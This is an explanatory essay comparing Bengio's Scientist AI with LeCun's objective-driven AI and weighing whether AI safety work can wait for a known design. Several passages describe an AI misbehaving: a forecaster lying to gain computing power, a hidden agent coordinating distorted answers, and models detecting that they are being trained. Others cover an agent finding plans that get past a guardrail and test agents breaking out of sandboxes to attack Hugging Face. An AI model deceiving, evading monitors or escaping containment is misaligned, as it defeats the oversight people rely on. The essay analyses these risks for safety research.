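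An LLM trained on a drug company's claim that its drug works becomes slightly more likely to write similar claims. Bengio wants a system that works out why the company made the claim. LawZero would therefore label most training text as "communication acts". The label would tell the system that the company said the drug works, which is true even if the drug is useless. Only things like direct measurements, proven theorems and the output of computer programs would be labeled as plain facts. Whenever the system learned from a claim, it would also have to estimate the probability that the claim was true. This would give it practice with factual questions about politics or psychology, where long lists of verified facts aren't available. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that they are still assuming the skill carries over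 to those subjects.

Bengio's 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. LeCun's world model predicts the results of actions so that an agent can choose among them, while Bengio's is meant to explain the data. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of one illness, for which a drug helps 10% of people, and a 40% chance of another, for which it helps 80%. The inference machine should put the chance that the drug helps at 38%, because it averages over both theories, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the likelier one.

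There are too many theories for an exact calculation, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates it. In LawZero's newer version, this network, called the Predictor, can answer immediately or after processing explanations that another component writes in ordinary language.

### Why it should have no hidden goals

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but it could only output probabilities and would have no preference about what happens. They would label the training text to try to stop the system from picking up human drives by imitation.

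Bengio also worries that trial-and-error training can give an AI unwanted goals. LawZero tries to prevent this with a rule it calls consequence invariance, which forbids developers to reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its predictions. The Predictor learns only to explain a fixed set of past data.

Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could gain by lying to get more computing power, or by making the world easier to predict, for instance by getting people to kill each other. A system trained only to explain past data gains nothing by changing future events.

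Self-fulfilling predictions are a separate problem. If voters trust an election forecast enough, whichever candidate the system predicts may win because of the prediction, so the system could choose the winner and still be correct. In LawZero's design, the Predictor estimates what would happen if a particular forecast were published, a question with a single best answer. Ordinary code outside the Predictor then selects what to release, under written rules people can inspect.

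In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues proved a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Untrained networks are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

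The paper argues that R is tiny, because a Predictor with a harmful plan would have to consistently call many dangerous steps safe. Bengio used the game of Go to make a similar point in Montreal in February 2026, according to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026). If a player has a 1% chance of making each of 100 good moves by luck, the chance of making them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

That is why an untrained network can't play Go, but training searches for good moves, so trained networks play it superbly. Rarity therefore protects against dangerous Predictors only if training doesn't accidentally push towards them, and the argument depends heavily on C. The paper gives reasons to expect C to be small, mainly that nothing in the training rewards harm, but nobody has measured it. The theorem also covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, not honest mistakes, misuse, hostile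 prompts or the safety of agents that people build with the Predictor.

### Guarding an agent

Bengio would first use the Predictor to check the actions of ordinary AI agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chance that this will cause harm, and a separate program blocks the patch if the estimate is above a set threshold.

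Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions in a week. The Predictor gives 20 of them a 30% chance of causing harm, 100 a 3% chance, 1,000 a 0.1% chance, and the rest practically none. If these estimates are accurate, about ten of the actions would be harmful. Suppose also that each harmless action the guardrail blocks costs $50 in staff time, and each harmful one it lets through costs $10,000.

| Block at or above | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked | Total cost |
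|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 14 | $40,700 |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 111 | $15,550 |
| 0.05% | 10 | 0 | 1,110 | $55,500 |

The middle threshold is the cheapest of the three. More generally, blocking an action is worthwhile when its chance of harm is above 50/(50 + 10,000), or about 0.5%. If each harmful action cost $1 million instead, that figure would fall to 0.005% and the strictest threshold in the table would become the cheapest, even though 99% of the actions it blocks are harmless. A company guarding against catastrophe would therefore have to tolerate many false alarms, and would be tempted to loosen the threshold. Bengio thinks society should decide how much risk to accept.

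The rule in the July paper is slightly different. It blocks an action if acting would raise the odds of harm by a set factor compared with doing nothing. A rise from one in a million to two in a million then counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 2%, unless the designers choose to ignore such small probabilities.

This rule assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. If attackers are already exploiting a software flaw, blocking the patch may be more dangerous than installing it. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where inaction is risky need separate analysis.

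### LeCun's objection

In February 2026 Bengio presented his ideas at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. LeCun replied that no system is useful without an objective, and that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe" because they have none. Bengio answered that he opposed hidden and uncontrolled goals, not all goals, and that people could use a predictor to build an agent. Second-hand accounts are the main record of this exchange of posts, so the wording is less certain than the positions. But both men have said similar things elsewhere. LeCun called LLMs intrinsically unsafe in 2023, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted a description of a podcast in which he repeats this and explains where he disagrees with Bengio and Hinton.

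The dispute is partly about what "objective" means. A Scientist AI is trained with the objective of explaining its data well, but in use it has no objective about the state of the world. Neither does a weather model, which is still useful. So LeCun's claim is wrong about predictors, but it is right about machines that have to book a flight or run a factory, because they need some way to tell a good result from a bad one.

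LeCun says LLMs have no objective, because they do not check their answers against a goal, while Bengio says they absorbed too many goals in training. Both can be right, because a system can behave as if it had goals that no designer wrote down. Both men object to such systems, but LeCun would write the goals into the machine, while Bengio would first train a machine without any and then add them from outside.

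Bengio also conceded to 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he could have explained part of his plan better. He said the next step in his programme after the guardrail was to build a safe agent from the Predictor, whereas his 2025 paper had listed turning a Scientist AI into an agent among the ways the system could go wrong. LeCun was therefore partly criticising an impression that Bengio himself had created.

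### The two designs compared

To make an agent, Bengio would have the Predictor estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. Suppose a quick way of repairing a company's database has a 95% chance of success and a 4% chance of harm, and a slower way has an 80% chance of success and a 0.2% chance of harm. If the agent rejects any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, it takes the slower way. LeCun's objective-driven AI would make much the same comparison by adding a guardrail cost to a task cost. The designs differ more in how they calculate these numbers.

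| | LeCun's objective-driven AI | Bengio's Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goals are | In the agent's cost module | In code and questions outside the Predictor |
| Who sets them | Designers fix the guardrails; users give tasks | Users give tasks; society or the designers define harm and set the threshold |
| What it must learn | How the world responds to actions, and which states lead to high costs later | Which claims are true, what causes what, and what people mean by harm |
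| If a learned part is wrong | The search may choose a harmful plan that looks cheap | The guardrail may pass a harmful action or block a harmless one |

LeCun has long wanted machines to have internal goals. *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017), a talk he gave nine years before the Delhi exchange, described an agent whose objective was partly "hardwired and immutable" and partly trainable. According to *World Modeling Workshop 2026*, he said at the Montreal workshop in February 2026 that guardrails of this kind cannot be circumvented, but his claim assumes that the machine correctly predicts the penalties they impose.

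LeCun's design had trouble turning a word like "harm" into a number, and Bengio has a better answer to this problem. He thinks it is essentially impossible to write a formula for harm for anything that involves people, so the Predictor would work with the ordinary word and all its possible meanings. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to a reading of "harm" under which an action has a 0.1% risk, and 30% to a stricter reading under which the risk is 20%. The weighted average is about 6%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the action. Ambiguity therefore makes the guardrail more cautious if the Predictor gives the stricter reading enough weight.

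Scientist AI should also be better at handling ignorance. If steam fogs the camera of LeCun's kitchen robot, the ideal response is to estimate a high chance that somebody is standing there unseen. LeCun's planner could use such an estimate, but Bengio's system would mainly learn to be honest about uncertainty. Neither design is safe if the system is confident and wrong. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues more generally that any proof of a system's safety depends on the world, and therefore on a model of it.

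The hardest case for both men is an agent whose search finds plans that the guardrail misjudges, which is the problem Byrnes raised about LeCun's critic. Bengio admits that a capable agent could get past a separately trained guardrail this way, much as people find prompts that get past an LLM's safeguards. He proposes training both as one network that also estimates how reliable its answers are. The agent would then be trained to avoid plans for which the guardrail's answers are unreliable by that estimate. This might work well, but the estimate is also learned, so a plan that the network wrongly rates as both safe and familiar would still pass.

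Bengio and colleagues write in the July paper that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't need such a definition for the Predictor, because nothing in its training searches for ways around the definition they use. An agent built on the Predictor would search for plans that the definition doesn't count as harmful, so Bengio needs a new proof for agents. He told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics works for agents, but the July paper leaves them to future work.

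### Does good prediction require goals?

Some critics doubt that a system can understand the world very well without goals of its own. At the Montreal workshop, an audience member suggested to Bengio that animals became capable because they had to act, and asked whether removing agency from an AI would limit what it could do. Bengio replied that engineers don't have to follow evolution's path and could add agency later, under human control.

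Scientists also learn by choosing experiments, which looks like pursuing a goal. Bengio distinguishes making the best prediction from existing data, which requires no action in the world, from deciding which new data to collect. To guide that decision, a good predictor can calculate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and a guardrail can rule out the dangerous ones. The distinction is sound, but a system that picks and runs experiments is an agent, so Bengio has shown only that the predictor inside it doesn't need goals. A predictor that never collects its own data may also fall behind rivals that do.

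A subtler worry is that training for accuracy could produce a hidden agent by accident, because planning is useful for predicting people who plan. Bengio answers that the system can model a liar without lying, just as a detective can. A hidden agent would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way to do serious harm, and training penalises each distortion. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might still hold beliefs it can't put into words, which people therefore can't check by asking. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* summarises a talk in which Bengio makes the more modest claim that the system may withhold what it knows, but people can trust it when it is highly confident.

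*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different problem. If someone asks the system how to cure cancer, it might honestly describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The Predictor wouldn't care whether anyone carried out the plan, but people still might. Bengio's guardrail would estimate the harm of releasing the answer, but this helps only if the Predictor knows the agent would be dangerous.

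### Users and competitors

A predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move it rates highest. Similarly, a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer and report the result.

Bengio and colleagues described this loop themselves in 2025 and proposed a second Scientist AI to screen the questions and answers. But whoever runs the system can remove the screen. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his guarantees cover harm an AI does of its own accord, not harm people use it to cause. He said someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could tell it to fend for itself. He wants laws and treaties to deal with such people. He has come to think that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because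 he now sees a way to prevent the accident.

Competition may be a bigger obstacle, since companies racing to build agents won't wait for LawZero. Bengio agrees that they won't, and he plans to make safety cheap enough for them to adopt. Scientist AI would use the same kinds of neural network and much the same raw text as an LLM, with different labels and a different training objective. He even expects it to reason better than an LLM. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, was sceptical because, if that were true, companies should already be investing in it. Bengio replied that they were too busy with small improvements to their current method, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. The second reason was fair at the time, but it no longer applies because the mathematics was published in July.

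The amount of computing power a guardrail would need is also unclear. Wiblin suggested that a company would need about twice the computing power to train both an agent and an equally capable Scientist AI to watch it, and Bengio roughly agreed. Bengio had said earlier in the interview that a guardrail could manage with less because it specialises in predicting harm. But his 2025 paper says that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent may get around it. Companies are most likely to accept a guardrail that needs less computing power, but that version gives the least protection against the most capable agents.

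Wiblin also argued for improving present methods. If patching the worst faults in today's systems cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, he reasoned, that would be worth four times as much as removing the last 10%. If patches work that well, this is a good argument for putting most of the effort into them. Bengio replied that people should do both, since his approach would cost a small fraction of what the companies spend, and that he couldn't accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe.

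### Results so far

As of December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published tests of a trained Scientist AI. The July paper contains no experiments, and it specifies what the labelling of the training text must achieve but does not give a finished method. That month, the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale.

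In one experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal signals of existing LLMs from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families as the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a disturbance long used in training. The researchers suggest that a model might use such disturbances to detect that it is being trained. This supports Bengio's distrust of current models, but it is not evidence that his alternative works.

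Bengio described two planned tests to 80,000 Hours. In the first, LawZero would train small models with under 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune a larger existing model with the Scientist AI objective and check whether deception falls as training continues. The second test is closer to what companies could use, but the mathematical guarantees would not apply because the model would already have learned to imitate people.

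LawZero must also show that honesty doesn't make a model less capable, and its early experiments had trouble measuring this. Most of the openly available models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio thinks their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. A lower score after Scientist AI training could therefore mean that the model had lost real ability, or only that the training had undone some of this tailoring to the tests.

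## Can safety work wait until there is a design to make safe?

LeCun and Bengio have each proposed a safer kind of AI, but neither has published tests of one. LeCun has often argued that it is too early to worry about controlling very intelligent machines because no one has a working design for them. His argument is much the same as it was in 2019, although AI has changed a great deal since then.

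### From angels to turbojets

In the Facebook thread, LeCun asked for "a hint of a beginning of a design" for a machine that could act intelligently on its own. Without one, he wrote, the participants were arguing about the sex of angels, a French idiom for a pointless debate.

LeCun explained his position at more length in April 2023, in an online talk with Ng transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter, signed by Bengio and Russell, asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. LeCun replied that future systems would not follow "the same blueprint" as ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that new ideas would make them much more controllable. He thought it premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe before somebody had a blueprint with a chance of achieving it, and said nobody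 can "design seatbelts for a car if the car doesn't exist". VentureBeat quoted the blueprint remark in almost the same words at the time, although its report attributes some of Ng's praise for GPT-4 to LeCun.

Aviation became LeCun's favourite comparison. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. That July, OpenAI announced that it would try to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. LeCun replied on Twitter that nobody simply "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, because engineers make them reliable by repeatedly refining the design.

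Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of that OpenAI programme, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied in a post that people first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something cleverer than a house cat (quoted in Ha, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun says worries about AI’s existential threat are ‘complete B.S.’*). Apart from the reference to a cat, his wording was nearly the same as in 2019.

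In June 2026 he told the political scientist Francis Fukuyama that banning superintelligence would be like banning turbojets in 1920. His earlier comparisons were about whether safety research was worth doing yet, while this one was about whether governments should act.

### Three claims in one argument

LeCun's comparisons combine three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Safety work is impossible before the design exists. To show this, LeCun would need evidence that what people learn about one kind of AI is useless for the next.
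- Safety work is unnecessary for now, because present systems are weak. This requires evidence that neither they nor their immediate successors can do serious damage.
- Safety work will happen anyway, as engineers refine the design. For this, faults have to appear while they are still small, and the people who find them need both the time and the motive to fix them.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. If safety work were impossible without a design, anyone who expected the design soon would not be reassured, and might conclude that nobody should look for the design. LeCun's confidence must therefore come from his belief that present systems are weak and that engineers will fix later ones.

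### Does safety work need a design?

Russell did not think safety work could wait for a design. His 2019 argument applied to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, so it did not depend on how a future system would do it. LeCun replied, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". He said that engineers train a system in advance to optimise an objective, and the system then carries out its task without regard to that objective, so it has no way to depart from what it learned. Photo-labelling software, for instance, makes fewer errors because of its training, but once it is on a phone it is not trying to reduce errors, so it will never lock out a user who keeps taking photographs that are hard to label.

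This was a good reply at the time. Russell's coffee robot compares plans while it works, and few products did that in 2019. LeCun added that, outside games and simple simulations, nobody had a good design for an objective-driven machine that could invent new strategies. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents were doing something close to this. Hundreds of them attacked another company during a test, although nobody had given them that strategy. LeCun can still point out that an LLM agent has no explicit objective function to consult as it works, but he can no longer say that only a new design could produce the kind of behaviour Russell described.

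Russell's argument also applies to LeCun's plans. LeCun wants a machine that searches for ways to meet its objectives and has fixed guardrails. Russell warned about fixed objectives in general, and a fixed guardrail is part of a fixed objective. People can ask whether the guardrails leave out anything important before the rest of the design is finished.

The history of flight suggests that some safety work carries over from one design to another. LeCun chose 1930 as a year when the turbojet had not been invented, but Frank Whittle, a young British air force officer, applied for a patent on one that January. The first jet aircraft flew nine years later. By 1930 Britain had been investigating air accidents for 15 years, and American officials were inspecting aircraft and licensing pilots under a law of 1926. The investigators and officials didn't need to know how a jet engine would work, because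 jets would need investigators and trained pilots too. But they could not have told Whittle which alloys would survive the heat inside his engine, because finding out required running one.

Some AI safety research depends on a system's design, and some doesn't. Turner and colleagues proved their theorem about shutdown without mentioning neural networks, and a sandbox has to be secure whatever runs inside it. But a monitor that reads an LLM's written reasoning may be useless for a machine that plans without words. LeCun is right that work on such monitors could be wasted if companies abandon LLMs, but it is among the most useful safety work available while they keep using them.

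LeCun has not consistently held that safety work must wait. When Ng said in their 2023 talk that "doubling down on AI safety" would be more constructive than a pause, LeCun agreed. His 2022 proposal for guardrails is also safety work on a machine that nobody has built.

### What it costs to start late

Bengio's replies are mostly about time. In the thread, he had warned that with more powerful agents, mistakes would do more harm and people would have less time to react. His July 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make AI with human-level or greater abilities behave as its developers intend. Laws and treaties also take years to prepare, so he wants governments to begin while it is still uncertain when such AI will arrive. He rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs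 every other consideration, because he does not think the chance of catastrophe is tiny.

Suppose making a new kind of AI safe takes eight years of work, and companies deploy it five years after somebody finds the design. If the safety work starts when the design appears, it finishes three years late. It would finish on time if people had already done three years of that work. The argument for starting now therefore requires only some of the early safety research to carry over to the new design, which in this example means enough to save three years.

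LeCun would say that the deployment date is not fixed. Verdict reports that he told the BBC people won't build something once they realise it is unsafe. Companies would then wait until year eight, and the late start would delay the product without harming anyone. But for that to happen, a company has to realise in time that its machine is unsafe, then give up three years of sales to any rival that is less careful or has not noticed the problem.

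Ng relied more on human-level AI being far away. He said it was perhaps 50 years off and that a six-month pause would achieve little in that time. People could put off an eight-year job for decades if they knew they had 50 years, but they don't know that. In the same talk, LeCun said only that machines would match or surpass people "in the next few decades". That could mean 20 years or 40, which is too vague for deciding when to start.

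If researchers start early, some of their work will turn out to be useless. How that wasted work compares with the harm from starting late depends on how dangerous the machine is, and the two sides disagree about that. The comparison therefore cannot settle the argument by itself, but it does show that LeCun cannot justify waiting only by claiming that advanced AI is not here yet.

### Would gradual progress give enough warning?

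LeCun's main answer to the worry about timing is that no superhuman machine will appear suddenly. On Twitter in 2023 he wrote that with every technology, engineers make a prototype, try it on a small scale, fix the problems and then deploy it more widely, at which point governments set safety standards. A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* gave a more modest version of his position, in which the problem looks manageable in a variety of ways and the chance of disaster today is very low, so people can push ahead and reconsider if things look bleak. The commenter, though sympathetic, thought LeCun went too far when he called a very rapid takeoff "utterly impossible".

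Whether that plan works depends on how fast the danger grows compared with how fast people can respond. Suppose engineers find a fault in a small trial and take two years to fix it. If the damage such a fault could do doubles every five years, it grows by about a third in that time. If it doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold, even though progress is gradual in both cases.

LeCun's comparison with aircraft also shows that learning from failure can be deadly. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that airliners became extremely safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. After each crash, people could still change the next aircraft, but Bengio worries about an AI failure so large that nobody could build the next version.

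Aviation became safe partly because manufacturers refined their engines, but also because governments employed investigators and grounded aircraft. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) begins with the claim that "AI safety will not be solved on its own". LeCun might well agree, since he told Ng that a regulatory agency eventually makes sure that cars and aircraft are safe. If so, the refinement he relies on includes work by people whose main job is safety, and there is still the question of when they should start.

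Ng also argued for calm on the grounds that governments can make companies shut down their servers, whereas no government can switch off a virus that has escaped from a laboratory. This is a good argument about a model that runs only on its owner's computers, but a poor one about models that anybody can download, which LeCun wants companies to release, or about agents that have already broken into someone else's system.

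### Is there still no relevant design?

LeCun told TIME in 2023 that he and others had been surprised by how well LLMs worked, but he called them an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. In February 2026 he told a conference near Delhi that superintelligence would come, "no doubt", but not through LLMs, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). He said even the most sophisticated LLMs could not match a cat's intelligence.

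He was blunter in a lecture that spring, saying that investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and calling this "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He calls people who believe LLMs will get there "LLM-pilled". French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, saying that they "took the pill, and now they're hypnotized". He also said that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", mocking a phrase used by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

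LeCun makes exceptions for coding and mathematics. In a speech to the United Nations Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he said that LLMs are smart in these fields and can invent new things "a little bit". A computer can check whether a new program or theorem is correct, so a model can practise on many problems and learn from the results. He thinks AI systems can hardly improve themselves in other fields.

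In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) notes that many people considered it the hardest open problem in mathematics. The table compares some of LeCun's statements with what had happened by December 2026.

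| Year | LeCun's statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Present machines "can't really plan at all" and only repeat stored plans | LLM agents plan and carry out long programming tasks |
| 2023 | LLMs are an off-ramp | The most capable agents are still LLMs |
| 2026 | In coding and mathematics, LLMs invent "a little bit" | Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| 2026 | No "country of geniuses in a data center next year" | Undecided until the end of 2027 |
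| 2026 | No human-level AI in the next two or three years | Undecided until 2028 or 2029 |

His forecasts about LLMs have mostly been too low. But he had already treated mathematics as a separate case before the Riemann proof, so the proof is evidence against his estimate of how much LLMs could do there, but not against his explanation of why they do well.

However, that explanation applies to more fields than he suggests. If LLMs become capable wherever a computer can check the result, they should also become good at breaking into computers, since a program can tell whether the attempt worked. OpenAI's hacking test used a hidden code to check this. A system can therefore be dangerous in fields where practice is easy and still be hopeless in others.

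AI research is largely coding and mathematics, so LLMs that are good at both may help people find the new design LeCun is looking for, perhaps sooner than he expects. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, responded to the proof by warning that superintelligence was arriving. Giella quotes him as writing that it is hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems.

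Wang's opinion is not evidence that this will happen. LeCun can reply that a design for understanding the physical world needs testing on data from that world, which takes time however quickly the code is written. But it is not enough for him to say that self-improvement works only in coding and mathematics, because self-improvement within those fields could still produce a different kind of system.

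### The superintelligence that cannot drive

LeCun now answers by pointing to AI's limits in the physical world. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* that, after the Riemann proof, he joked that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence). When Elon Musk said that superintelligence was here, LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026).

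LeCun had used the same test with Ng in 2023. If AI were close to human level, he said, people would already have "level 5" cars, which can drive themselves anywhere a person could. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun estimated that an LLM trains on about a trillion words, which would take a person about 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. In a March 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he asked why LLMs can pass the bar exam but cannot learn to clear a dinner table in one go, as a ten-year-old can.

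These examples show that LLMs learn very inefficiently, and there is a technical reason to expect trouble with robots. An LLM can assign a probability to each possible next token because text uses a limited set of them, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun therefore wants a new method for learning from noisy, continuous data such as images, video and sound. According to ThePrint, he argues that a four-year-old has taken in as much information as an LLM gets from its training data, and has learned far more about the world from it.

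Driving is less useful as a measure of danger. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, though only in areas their operators have prepared for, so the gap is narrower than LeCun's joke implies. A system also does not need to be able to drive to do damage through a computer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could not have cleared a table or jumped onto one like a cat, but those limits do not help anyone keep them in a sandbox. To show that safety work is unnecessary for now, LeCun has to show that present systems lack dangerous abilities, not just some of the abilities that people and cats have.

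He could make a better argument, that software that cannot handle the physical world needs people to run its power stations, repair its cables and make its chips, so it could not keep running without them. This is a reason to think extinction unlikely while that dependence lasts. It is less reassuring about a system that pays people or deceives them into working for it.

LeCun is calm about present AI because it does not understand the physical world, but that weakness may not last long. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build machines that do understand it, and he expects future superintelligence to come from this kind of research. If AMI Labs succeeds, people will have to make the new design safe without the protection that weakness gave them, and by his argument they should only just be starting work on safety.

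### Can a design be both unknown and controllable?

LeCun told TIME that engineers had not begun to solve the safety problem "because we don't even have a good design" for superintelligent AI. In the same answer, he said he knew a way to make such systems safe, by hard-wiring objectives they must obey. LeCun (2024) repeated both ideas in slides for a Harvard talk, writing that AI was "nowhere near" human level and that its successor should be safe by design. He told the conference near Delhi that his world model would be more powerful and more controllable than LLMs. It is hard to see how he can know this if nobody knows what the design will be.

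The best defence of LeCun is that by "unknown" he means unfinished. He knows the general form of his machine but does not yet know how to make its world model good enough. This is not a contradiction, since an architect can likewise promise that a building will have fire escapes before deciding how many floors it will have.

LeCun's promise that people will be able to control the machine undermines the case for waiting. If he knows enough about the design to make that promise, other researchers know enough to start checking it. If his outline is too vague to check, it can't justify the promise either. Byrnes started checking in 2023, when he asked what code would go in the cost module.

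LeCun could instead make the promise conditional and say that advanced AI will be controllable because people will refuse to build any other kind. To support that claim, he would need to know very little about the machine, but he would have to predict how people will behave. They would have to recognise an uncontrollable system before turning it on, and then every company and government able to build it would have to hold back.

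He could also ask how his opponents know that an unknown design will be dangerous. Russell can answer that his claim is conditional, since he expects trouble from a capable machine if it has a fixed objective that leaves out things people care about. Bengio says that nobody has shown how to make such machines safe, which could be true even if they turn out to be harmless. A person can recommend safety research without being sure that disaster is coming, just as a household can buy insurance without expecting a fire, but someone who recommends delaying the research has to be much more confident about the outcome.

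### What would change LeCun's mind?

Rob Bensinger, who has long worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put this question to LeCun in June 2026. LeCun does not appear to have answered it in public. He came closest in the 2023 talk, when an audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. He said that if a small trial of a product revealed real harm, rather than potential or imagined harm, its makers should stop deploying it, but he did not think this would justify banning AI research.

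The attack on Hugging Face came from a test and did real harm, but LeCun blamed the sandboxes when he spoke to Forlini. That is consistent with what he said in 2023, when he promised only to stop a faulty product. But if he blames each incident on a badly designed test, no number of incidents will count as evidence about AI in general. He would need to say how many such failures, or how serious a failure, would suggest that the companies cannot control what they are building.

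LeCun's house cat comparison could provide another test if he made it precise. He would have to name the tasks that would show a relevant design exists and say what safety work should then begin. One task might be clearing an unfamiliar kitchen table after one demonstration. Without such a list, nobody can tell whether the time for safety work has come, and LeCun can always point to something that machines still do badly.

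### The argument over SB 1047

The dispute moved into legislation in 2024, when the Californian state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. No model known to the public at the time had used that much computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. These requirements were meant to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage.

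LeCun had told Ng that governments should regulate products but not research and development. He opposed SB 1047 on similar grounds, arguing that developers would stop work if the law held them responsible for what other people did with their technology. Meta, his employer at the time, also opposed the bill. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig signed a letter supporting it, which called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

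LeCun's doubts about designing rules for unknown machines are partly justified here. The legislators had to guess which future models would be dangerous, and the amount of computing used in training may be a poor measure of that danger. But the duties depended much less on the design. A developer can write a safety plan and prepare a means of shutdown for almost any kind of AI, as long as the model stays on computers the developer controls.

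Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In 2026, Giella reports, he launched a plan for more state oversight of AI, including a framework for shutting down rogue agents.
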